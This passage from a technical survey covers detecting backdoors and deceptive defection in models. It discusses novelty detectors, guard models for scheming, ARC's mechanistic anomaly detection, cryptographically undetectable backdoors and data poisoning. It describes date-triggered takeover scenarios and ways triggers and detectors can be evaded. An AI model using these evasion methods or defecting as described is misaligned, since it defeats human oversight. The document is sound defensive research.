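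In the game, the same detector catches every trigger and rejects 5% of innocent inputs, so it wins 97.5% of the time. The figures differ so much because the coin makes triggers as common as innocent inputs, whereas only one in a million actual inputs is a trigger. The voting defence needs the same correction, since its 1% bound on false alarms, for d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, would allow 10,000 false alarms in a million ordinary inputs.

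According to Pichler and colleagues, the published results for almost all defences that inspect a model for backdoors cover only backdoored models and give no false-alarm rate for clean ones.

Flagging novel inputs narrows the search from a million inputs to 50,000, but the trigger may be no more novel than the others flagged. When the trigger is compared with equally novel inputs, the total variation distance is zero, so the input alone gives the defender a chance of exactly one half of telling them apart. For a date trigger, flagging may not even narrow the search much, because from 2032 on the detector would flag far more than 5% of inputs.

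### How novelty detectors perform on language models

A detector's measured performance depends heavily on how much the novel inputs differ from ordinary ones. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. They set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, then measured the share of novel inputs it also accepted. One standard detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from the average for ordinary inputs, adjusted for how much those vary in each direction. It accepted only 2.4% of Reddit posts but 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

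This method averages over all the tokens of a text, which can hide unusual ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore developed a detector that learns which tokens to weight more heavily. It accepted only 13% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 4.67% of novel inputs on average over four collections. The same method did much worse on a model that translates English into French. It accepted 75% of novel inputs on average using the representation of the input, and 70% using that of the output. It accepted 95.1% of one collection of news texts using input representations, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random.

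In these experiments, the researchers knew what the model had trained on. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the training data for large language models are often secret and very broad, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution counts as ordinary. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a proxy for unfamiliarity. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words of a text. For OLMo, whose training data are public, it correlates strongly with how often a statement's short word sequences occur in those data. A defender could use this proxy without samples from D, but an attacker might be able to influence the perplexity if the suspect model supplied it.

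Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the problem of defection, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added two novelty scores to its output, one based on perplexity and one on Mahalanobis distance. In every case they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that a guard model with 9 billion parameters caught, first for conversations like those in its training data and then for the seven excluded kinds of failure.

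| Failure | Unusual part | Guard model alone | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations like those in training | None | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | Prompt | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | Prompt | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | Prompt | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Prompt | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Response | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Response | 49.9% | 59.9% |
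| Controlling the user | Response | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The novelty scores can improve detection with little extra computation. In another family of models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both scores caught 36.7% by the same average, slightly more than one with 32 billion parameters and no novelty scores. But the scores cover the whole conversation, including the model's reply. In the last three kinds of failure, the prompts came from the same distribution as those in training, so a detector that saw only the input would have found nothing unusual. For the four kinds with unusual prompts, the average rose from about 12% to 18%, and almost all of the gain came from jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few tokens are odd in the deceptive tool calls, so averaging perplexity over the whole conversation dilutes the signal.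 A short trigger phrase in a long document could go undetected for the same reason.

They also measured false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs by translating ordinary safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with the perplexity score and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis score, although the threshold still allowed false alarms on only 1% of ordinary conversations. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the 98.4% to 7.6% and hardly changed the share of failures caught.

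This remedy is easy to apply once someone has confirmed that a new kind of input is harmless, but it would also make triggers of that kind look ordinary. If a backdoor responded to certain requests in Swahili, the 20 added conversations could stop the detector from flagging both those requests and the harmless ones. The defender would then have to examine how the model responds to them.

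## Defences that examine how the model reached its answer

A defender can judge an unfamiliar input by following the steps the model took to turn it into an answer. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic. Their main example is a defence for decision trees, where the computation is simple enough to follow by hand. The voting defence isn't mechanistic, because it uses only the labels f′ produces and ignores how f′ computes them.

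### Rejecting inputs that reach a deep leaf

A decision tree reads one bit of the input, branches left or right depending on its value, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A leaf's depth is the number of different bits the tree reads on the way there. If D is uniform, each extra bit halves the share of inputs that follow the path, so a random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The defender runs f′ on x′ once and rejects if the leaf is too deep.

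To see why this works, suppose that f* is valid, and consider all the inputs that reach the same leaf as x* in both trees. On every one of them, f returns f(x*) and f* returns f*(x*), so the functions disagree. These inputs can therefore have a total probability of at most ε. But an input reaches both leaves whenever it matches x* on the bits that the two trees read, and the number of these bits is at most the sum of the two depths. So

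2^(−(depth of x* in f + depth of x* in f*)) ≤ ε,

which means that the depths add up to at least log₂(1/ε). If ε is small, x* must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the trees.

The deep leaf is usually in f*, because random inputs rarely reach a deep leaf of f. A tree with s leaves has at most s at depth k or beyond, and a random input reaches each of these with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, so it reaches any of them with probability at most s/2ᵏ.

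For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and ε = 10⁻¹², the depths of the leaves that x* reaches in f and f* must add up to at least 40. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf of f with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, which bounds the rate of false alarms. The same bound applies to missed triggers, because whenever x* reaches a leaf of f at depth 19 or less, its leaf in f* has depth at least 21 and the defender rejects it. In general, for trees with up to s leaves, the defender loses at most about s√ε of games.

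Voting would give a much better guarantee here. If the trees read 100 bits, counting the possible trees shows that d is below 10,000, so voting would lose fewer than one game in six million. But each vote would need 200 billion labelled samples, whereas the depth test needs none and takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues point out that the depth test is faster than any learning algorithm for these trees could be.

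### The depth test when the trigger comes from elsewhere

Christiano and colleagues don't consider the case where the trigger and the innocent input both come from Q. The following analysis of that case is derived from their proof and is not a published result.

The constraint on the two depths still holds, because it concerns disagreement under D and applies to any x*. The other step assumed that x* was drawn at random from D, so its bound weakens under Q. The deep leaves of f have a total probability of at most s√ε under D, and therefore at most ws√ε under Q. With s = 1,000, ε = 10⁻¹² and w = 100, the bound on the loss rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. Once w exceeds 500, random guessing has a better guarantee. As in the proof for voting, both steps cover ordinary triggers but only one covers every trigger.

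A harmless tree can come close to this bound on false alarms. One example is a tree f that returns 0 unless the first 11 bits are all 1, in which case it returns the parity of the next nine. It has 523 leaves, 512 of them at depth 20. A Q with w = 100 can produce inputs that begin with eleven 1s about 4.9% of the time, and the defender rejects all of these inputs. If those 11 bits were the evidence that the year is 2032, the defender would reject a cooperative tree for treating the new year as a special case.

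An attacker who chooses Q freely can defeat the test by starting from an f that already has a deep leaf. Let f return 1 only if the first 40 bits are all 1, and let f* always return 0. They differ with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ under D, just below 10⁻¹². If Q produces only inputs that begin with forty 1s, f reaches a leaf at depth 40 and the defender rejects the innocent pair. The tree for f* has a single leaf at depth 0, so the defender accepts the backdoored pair and loses every game. Reversing the rule would not help, because the attacker could swap f and f*. In the standard game, D would produce a trigger of this kind only about once in a trillion games.

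The proof also assumes that the input bits are independent under D. Suppose that in training the second bit is always the opposite of the first. If f returns the first bit and f* returns the opposite of the second, the two trees agree on every training input. On an input from Q with a 1 in both places, f returns 1 and f* returns 0, but the depth test does not flag the input because each tree has read only one bit. Real data contain many correlations like this, and some of them will break in deployment. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar tests exist for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even when D isn't uniform. But a test that works for a correlated D could still fail on a Q that breaks the correlation.

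### A backdoor made of ordinary steps

A Boolean formula, which combines input bits with AND and OR gates, has no leaves whose depth the defender could check. A natural substitute is to look at the pair of values that arrives at each gate, and to reject if any gate receives a pair that would be rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found an example that defeats this test, which Christiano and colleagues include in their paper. With four bits, it is

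f = x₄ AND x₃

f* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

The two formulas differ only on the input 1110. Longer versions follow the same pattern, and the trigger is always a string of 1s followed by a single 0.

The formula f* processes the bits in order and keeps a running value. If the last bit of the input is 1, the running value is a copy of the latest bit. If the last bit is 0, the running value stays at 1 only while every bit so far is 1. The trigger is the one input that ends in 0 and keeps the running value at 1 throughout. But a running value of 1 is common, because it occurs in half of all inputs that end in 1, and a last bit of 0 is common too. In Read's construction, every gate receives each possible pair of values on at least an eighth of inputs. Only the combination across the whole formula is rare, and testing gates individually can't detect that.

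The defender could catch this backdoor by first rewriting f* as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃).

In the 41-bit version, the first bracket contains 40 bits and equals 1 with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so the trigger now stands out. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting as a possible defence for formulas, but they don't have a general method, and it is still unknown whether an efficient one exists.

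Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for larger circuits, given certain cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even though the trigger is an ordinary input and f* differs from f only on that input. They think training is unlikely to produce this particular construction, and find it more plausible that a trained model would be hard to read in a looser sense. However, a developer has records of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who knew the secret key the attacker used to build f* could easily detect the trigger.

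### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

Defences based on leaf depth or gate patterns apply only to particular kinds of function. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano, proposes an approach that could apply to any model. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows.) The defender first finds an explanation for the model's behaviour on a trusted set of inputs. For each new input, the defender checks whether that explanation also accounts for the model's behaviour, and flags the input if it doesn't.

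In the post's main example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the trusted data, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted images still look the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies because the atoms did not stay where they were.

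A novelty detector checks whether the input is unusual, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether the model handled it in an unusual way. ARC points out that a model can behave anomalously on an ordinary input or normally on a strange one. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore looks promising for triggers from outside D. It should accept a harmless request in an unfamiliar language if the model answers it in the usual way, and raise an alarm on an ordinary-looking request if that request switches the model to a different way of choosing its answer.

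Christiano and colleagues hope that mechanistic defences will carry over to deceptive alignment better than relearning would. A defence that located the part of the model that works out whether it is in training would not depend on a new round of training going better than the last. They admit they have few examples of such defences, and the proofs for decision trees give no reason to expect a guarantee that holds when the distribution changes.

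### Which reasons count as usual

A model's behaviour normally has many causes, and some of the bad ones might occasionally occur even in carefully prepared data. ARC therefore proposes letting the defender leave causes out of the explanation, as long as the rest still account for nearly all of the behaviour on the trusted set. The defender flags a new input if any such omission leaves the model's behaviour on that input unexplained.

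Suppose the diamond appears safe in 60% of the trusted data because nobody tried to steal it, in 39.9% because the lock held, and in 0.1% because someone tampered with the sensors. If the defender's explanation may leave out up to 0.5% of cases, it can leave out tampering, so a new case that only tampering explains raises an alarm. New cases in which the lock held don't raise one, because the lock accounts for too many cases to be left out.

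The allowance has to exceed the frequency of the bad causes and stay below that of the good ones. ARC gives the example of a billion equally common good causes. With an allowance of one in a billion, the defender could leave out any one of them, and even ordinary inputs would raise alarms. ARC also acknowledges that it has no adequate definition of an explanation yet, so nobody can run this procedure on a real model.

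### A date trigger and a check that never varied

A model that defects on a certain date is a hard case, because it may perform the same reasoning every day. Daniel Filan raised this case with Mark Xu, one of the researchers behind the backdoor game, in a 2023 interview for the podcast AXRP. The model plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and each day it checks what day it is. If training ended on day 40, the check has already run 40 times, so it isn't obvious that the defection on day 50 involves anything new.

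Xu replied that a good explanation of the model's behaviour in training has to mention the check. The model contains instructions for a takeover, and it never took over in training because the check always found that the day was before 50. On day 50 the check gives a different result for the first time, so the explanation no longer applies. The defender then raises an alarm without having to know what the model will do next.

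In a comment on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2022) gives a more precise version of this argument. Suppose that on every input the model chooses whether to tell the truth or turn against its operators, and that in training it always chooses to tell the truth. If the defender replaces this choice with the fixed answer "tell the truth", the simplified explanation still accounts for everything in training. It fails on the first input where the model chooses to lie, so the defender can flag that input.

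ARC's rule also answers the objection that a scheming model defects for its usual reason, which is to serve its long-term aims. Under this rule, the defender raises an alarm if any sufficiently good explanation of the training behaviour fails on an input. The explanation with the fixed decision fails on an input where the model defects, so the defender raises an alarm even though the explanation based on long-term aims covers both the good behaviour and the defection.

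The argument assumes that the decision was constant, or very nearly so, during training. If the model also deceived its operators in small ways and nobody noticed, the supposedly trusted data would contain deceptive decisions. The defender could still leave them out if they were rarer than the allowance. If they were more common, the fixed answer would no longer explain enough of the training behaviour, and the defence might not distinguish a large betrayal from the small deceptions in training.

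### Ordinary new inputs and false alarms

The rule that catches the date trigger also flags harmless changes. Xu gives the example of a model trained only on inputs from before 2024. When the date changes to 2024, a quantity that was constant in training takes a new value, and the defender may raise an alarm even though the model has no backdoor triggered by that year.

Xu thinks this is tolerable as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted inputs, a mechanism that never occurred among them should occur on roughly one new input in a million, so the defender can flag every input that uses a new mechanism. If the defender checks a flagged input and finds it harmless, they add its mechanism to the approved list.

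This estimate assumes that the model has a single rare mechanism and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If the model has k rare mechanisms and there are N trusted inputs, a new input from the same distribution raises a false alarm only if it is the sole input to activate some mechanism. At most k of the N + 1 inputs can meet that condition, and the new one is as likely as any other to be among them, so the false-alarm rate is at most k/(N + 1). With a million trusted inputs, this matches Xu's figure for one rare mechanism and gives a bound of about 1% for 10,000. The same argument gave d/m in the main theorem, with d in place of k, and it fails for the same reason if the new input comes from Q. If every input from 2032 onwards activates a mechanism that the trusted inputs never activated, the false-alarm rate can be 100%.

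Some new inputs may still count as familiar. Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has seen before. If it adds them by the same method, the defender should not raise an alarm. He hopes that a model writing news reports would also describe an unprecedented coup using its usual methods. Filan doubts that this works in general. If the model had to command an army during that coup, it would face a new problem, and its reasoning would resemble its earlier reasoning only at a very general level. At that level, a model that waits for a chance to take over and then takes over is also using the same reasoning throughout.

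In the diamond example, if no robber appears in the trusted data and the model then stops a robbery by an ingenious method, ARC concedes that the defender may find the method as suspicious as tampering, since neither happened before. Critics have offered more extreme cases, such as an AI that saves the diamond from a robber's swarm of nanobots by building its own swarm. It is hard to see how a definition of "usual reasons" could include this defence, which might rely on unfamiliar physics, and still exclude a clever way of fooling the cameras.

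The method for catching the scheming model makes this problem worse. It replaces a decision that was constant in training with its constant value. But whether a robber was present was also constant in training, and fixing that value at "no robber" leaves the new defence unexplained in the same way. A defender who allows only some constants to vary must decide which ones, and can't do so from the training data alone.

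### Why ARC began without a shift

paulfchristiano explains in the comments why ARC nevertheless started with the case where the distribution doesn't change. He was replying to a commenter called Vaniver, who argued that the most important tasks call for unusual reasons. If a model invents a treatment for an incurable cancer, for example, no earlier cure exists for comparison.

Christiano answers that deceptive alignment and ELK are already hard and worth solving without a distribution shift, and that this simpler case contains at least some of the central difficulties. He also thinks it unlikely that anyone can say much about the shifted case before solving the simpler one. He is more confident in this choice of research topic than in ARC's strategy for dealing with shifts. If the approach fails, he expects it to be because nobody can define an explanation properly or find explanations for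 the behaviour that matters.

This is a reasonable order for research, but a solution to the simpler case might not cover the triggers that people worry about most. As a partial remedy for deceptive alignment, ARC suggests flagging every input that the model handles in a new way for human review. That works if new mechanisms are rare and a delay does no harm. After a large change in deployment, people would have to review many inputs, most of them harmless, and ARC acknowledges that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

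Xu told Filan that the research would most likely produce nothing useful. If it succeeded, he expected it to work both with and without a shift, because there seemed to be many ways to extend a solution.

### Separating a new defence from a tampered sensor

One of these extensions uses the fact that tampering is fragile. If someone fakes the readings of two sensors and we undo half of the tampering, one sensor shows a diamond and the other doesn't. If we undo half of an honest defence, the robber may get the diamond, but then both sensors show that it is gone.

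ARC and Xu turn this into a test on the model's explanation. Suppose a camera and a scale each indicate a diamond in half of the training cases. They do so in the same half, because the same diamond causes both readings. If the readings were independent, both would indicate a diamond in only a quarter of cases. An explanation that accounts for nearly all of the training behaviour has to include this common cause. It can leave out the possibility that two separate faults occur together, because that hardly ever happened in training.

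The defender now raises an alarm if some explanation is good enough in training and accounts for the camera and scale readings separately on the new input, but not together. When the AI protects the diamond by building a wall, each reading depends on the diamond being there, so any explanation that covers the two readings separately must include the wall. The common cause from training then explains why they agree. When the AI has tampered with the camera and the scale separately, the defender can explain each reading by its own act of tampering without explaining why the two agree. The defender therefore raises an alarm for the tampering but not for the wall, although both are new.

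Xu illustrates the incentive with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three together build the wall, the fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale register one. Tampering costs two dollars, one less than building the wall, so an AI that minimises cost without this test would tamper.

The test has several weaknesses:

- Both acts of tampering may have a common cause. Filan suggests that the AI's wish to fake a diamond explains both readings. Xu answers that an explanation must include how the AI manipulated each sensor, but he isn't sure how well this holds up. If the AI hires people to do the tampering or builds another AI for it, the details are even harder to separate.
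- An honest defence can look fragile too. Suppose the robber tries to tamper with every camera and the AI protects them all. Undoing half of this defence leaves some cameras showing the truth and others not, which is the pattern that should indicate tampering by the AI.
- There may be too many partial explanations to check. One with 40 parts that the defender can keep or leave out has about a trillion subsets, so the defender needs an efficient way to search them.
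- Better sensors also change the relationships between readings. Xu would have the AI ignore a new camera until the defender had collected trusted data that included it.

ARC said in its 2022 post that it had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. The idea also addresses only part of the trigger problem. A model that defects openly, for example by deleting files on a certain date, does not need to make several sensors agree. To catch it, the defender would have to fall back on flagging new reasons in general and accept the resulting false alarms.

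### Experiments with quirky language models

Researchers have tested simpler detectors that need no formal explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names from an "Alice" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 names from a "Bob" group. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

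The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice names. They then had to distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on harder questions with other names. Both kinds of test prompt were unfamiliar, so this is fairly close to the comparison in which both are equally novel.

Some detectors measured how far the model's internal values lay from those on the trusted questions. Others came closer to examining causes by estimating how much the model's answer would change if its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, produced their average output. A third group estimated how such changes would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answers. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks for the same scoring rule, which compares each example with its nearest neighbours in the trusted data.

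| What the detector examined | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effects on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Estimated effects on a probe | 0.852 | 0.737 |

These scores are well above the 0.5 of random guessing, but the detectors still make many errors. If the anomaly scores of normal and anomalous prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 that was set to flag 1% of normal prompts would catch only about a fifth of the anomalous ones. Examining estimated effects instead of internal values gave almost no advantage on Mistral and did slightly worse on Llama. It sometimes gave a modest signal where internal values gave none, but simply combining the two did not improve the results.

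The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table averages over detectors instead.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of the failures on other tasks occurred because Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob on those tasks. But it did learn to do so for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little or no better than chance on average. Johnston and colleagues found that detection was generally easier when the name had a larger effect on the model's behaviour, though sentiment was an exception. No detector worked on every model and task.

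Harmless changes between the trusted and test data may cause part of the difficulty. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The average AUROC for Mistral on that set was only 0.524. But it was 0.909 on the population questions, which had a similarly extreme shift, so a shift of this kind doesn't always make the detectors fail.

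An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well just by checking whether the prompt mentioned Alice. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, a detector based on Mistral's internal values did better only on modular addition, and did much worse on many other tasks. A detector that examines a model's internal values can therefore be detecting little more than an unfamiliar word.

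The scores were also similar for questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and questions where they would disagree. For Mistral's internal values, they were 0.841 and 0.807 respectively. Similar scores would be expected whether the detectors responded to how the model reached its answer or to the group the name belonged to. Only the disagreements count in the backdoor game, because a trigger must change the output.

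Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that had access to the unlabelled test prompts. The best of these averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, a modest improvement over detectors trained on trusted data alone. They conclude that such methods may help when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and tests. The test prompts were also easier in one respect than a trigger that appears only in deployment, because both models had been trained on the Bob behaviour throughout fine-tuning. The detectors therefore had to detect a well-learned way of answering that was missing only from the trusted data.

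## Where other formal models of backdoors take their triggers from

In their work on data poisoning, Hanneke et al. and Chornomaz et al. draw the trigger at random from ordinary inputs. Pichler et al. instead give backdoored samples a distribution of their own. In most other formal models the attacker picks the trigger, so any guarantee for the defender has to rest on some other restriction.

### Triggers close to ordinary inputs

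Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few unimportant bits of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company could sell this service to anyone who wants a loan.

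One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible. The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns whatever the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original classifier. Without the private key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

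Triggers can be rare even though every input is close to one, because each trigger is close to many inputs. Suppose that an input has 10,000 bits, that D is uniform, and that an input is a trigger if its last 40 bits equal a secret function of the other 9,960. The attacker can turn any input into a trigger by changing at most 40 bits, or 0.4% of it. But only one of the 2⁴⁰ possible endings is right, so a random input is a trigger with probability about 10⁻¹². Each trigger is close to all the inputs with the same first 9,960 bits, of which there are about a trillion.

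If the attacker starts from random draws from D, these triggers lie inside the support of D but have a density ratio of 2⁴⁰. Their total variation distance from D is almost 1, so a defender who knew the secret function could recognise nearly all of them. To a defender who doesn't know it, the last 40 bits can look as random as in any other input. An input can also have zero probability under D and still be close to one that D could produce. For example, an input with the deployment bit set to 1 may differ from such an input only in that bit.

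The signature backdoor has a weakness in the standard game, where the defender has a full description of the model, because the model has to contain the public key and the procedure for checking signatures. A defender who finds them can use them to check each incoming input, whichever distribution the trigger came from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say they make no effort to hide this procedure.

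A second construction does hide the backdoor from defenders who can read the model. It covers certain simple networks whose first layer is random, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used for that layer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can then tell the network from one that was not tampered with. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the vector and use it too.

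### What smoothing assumes

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also analyse smoothing, a defence that relies on triggers being close to ordinary inputs. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. If two inputs are much closer together than the scale of the noise, their noisy copies are distributed almost identically, so their averages are almost the same. A small change to an input therefore can't change the average much, however maliciously the model was designed.

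The averaged model also has to remain accurate. The proof that it does relies on the correct function and the distribution of inputs being smooth. The defender must also know how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows the scale of the noise can make larger changes, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. Adding more noise protects against larger changes but reduces accuracy.

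Even when smoothing gives nearby inputs the same answer, that answer may be wrong. Alam and Saalmann (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that an attacker can corrupt the model everywhere in a ball around the target. The corrupted model can still satisfy the disagreement bound. If D is uniform over a ball in 100 dimensions, a ball of half the radius inside it has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The attacker can corrupt all of the smaller ball, and averaging at its centre won't help unless the noisy inputs often fall outside it.

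Smoothing therefore allows the trigger to be improbable under D but requires it to be close to an input that the model handles correctly. Smoothing is poorly suited to date triggers. Convincing evidence that the year is 2032 might be spread through a whole document, so adding it would be a large change by most measures. Where a small change does alter the date, a cooperative model should often change its answer, so the correct function isn't smooth there.

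### Turning a hard query into random ones

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) reverse the roles in the standard game. The attacker chooses the input x*, while nature chooses D and the correct labels. The defender runs the model on random inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer at x*, without trying to detect anything or trusting the model's own answer at x*.

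Parity functions show how this can work. Let D be uniform over all n-bit strings, let f be a parity function, and let the model be any function that disagrees with f on at most 1% of inputs. To evaluate x*, the defender draws a random string r and flips every bit of r where x* has a 1 to get a second string r′. Because f is a parity function, f(x*) is 1 exactly when f(r) and f(r′) differ. The strings r and r′ are each uniformly distributed, so the model is correct on both at least 98% of the time, whatever x* is. A majority vote over 11 repetitions is wrong less than three times in 100 million.

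The attacker gains nothing by choosing x* because the defender doesn't rely on the model's answer there. To defeat the method, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of inputs, which the defender could detect by measuring the model's accuracy on a modest number of correctly labelled samples.

The paper's theorems apply this idea to other functions. In the simplest theorem, D is uniform over a bounded convex region of n-dimensional space, and the labels are close to an affine function, which is a weighted sum plus a constant. The defender draws two points on a line through x*, chosen so that each point on its own is uniform over the region. The model's answers at these points determine a straight line, which the defender extends to x* to estimate the label there. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

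The theorem covers every x* in the region, including any that the attacker picks with full knowledge of the defence. Except with negligible probability, the result is within a fixed margin of a reference function that depends only on D and its labels. This limits the attacker's influence on every such input, but the paper guarantees accuracy only on average over D.

In high dimensions, the two random points tend to lie far from x*, so extending the line magnifies small errors. The theorem requires the model's error on most inputs to be 20n times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. With n = 100, errors of 0.001 can grow to 2. For polynomials of degree k, the defender uses k + 1 points, and the factor grows roughly as (nk²)ᵏ. However, the affine version needs no labelled samples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n.

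A different method produces a whole clean model at once. It works for functions of uniformly random bits, such as shallow decision trees, that are close to a combination of parities, none of which has a very small weight. The defender finds the relevant parities by querying the suspect model, then estimates their weights from clean labelled samples. The new model is almost independent of anything the attacker did.

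In all of these results, "every input" means every input in the region over which D is uniform. Suppose the deployment bit is always 0 in training, and the attacker has added it to the parity function. If the bit is 1 in x*, it is also 1 in exactly one of r and r′, so that query falls outside the support of D. The model answers that query incorrectly, so the defender gets f(x*) wrong every time.

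For parity functions, the method tolerates a non-uniform D, as long as D covers the whole domain. Suppose no set of inputs is more than c times as probable under the uniform distribution as under D. The model is then wrong on at most a fraction cε of uniform draws, so each repetition fails with probability at most 2cε. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and c = 10⁶, that is at most 0.2%. This bound is a short derivation of ours, not a result from the paper, and it doesn't depend on Q. It holds even if the attacker uses the same trigger in every game, whereas the guarantee for voting became worthless once triggers were 34 times as probable under Q as under D.

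This approach requires a strong assumption about the correct function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues observe that no defence of their kind can work for all distributions, and they don't know in general which distributions allow one. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this sort. To defend against a date trigger this way, the defender would have to replace a request full of evidence about 2032 with several requests typical of training, whose answers together determined the right response to the original.

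### Reconstructing the trigger rule from examples

A defender who has already seen some triggers can try to learn the rule behind them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could use poisoned training data to install a rule that no efficient defender could reconstruct. Kaneko proves that the attacker cannot do this if the rule enters training only through the labels.

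The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, uses the secret rule to label each one as a trigger or not, and trains the model to misbehave on the triggers. If the attack works on fresh inputs from the same distribution, the model has learned the rule, because its misbehaviour shows which inputs it classifies as triggers. Training is therefore a way to learn the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and do just as well. So if no efficient method can learn a rule, the attacker can't install it this way.

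The proof requires the attacker's training inputs, the inputs that test the attack and the defender's examples to come from the same distribution. The attacker may choose Kaneko's distribution with the secret rule in mind and can fill it with triggers, whereas triggers are rare in the D of the standard game. The defender also receives labels marking which inputs are triggers. In the terms of the standard game, the defender has labelled samples from Q.

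Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoored models had to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products and divided the sum by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. About half of all sequences were triggers under either rule.

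The table shows the range across the four models when the attacker used 10,000 triggers and the defender had 10,000 examples. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

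Under the hard rule, the backdoored models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised examples without learning the rule. The experiment uses only 16 numbers, too few for cryptographers to consider the problem hard, so it tests what ordinary training can learn.

In a second experiment, on text, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k raised from 1 to 10 to make the rule more complex. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last, and looked for the smallest that gave an error of 5%. At every k, the attacker's and defender's typical required sample sizes were equal or one step apart. For three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger, the attacker's average accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

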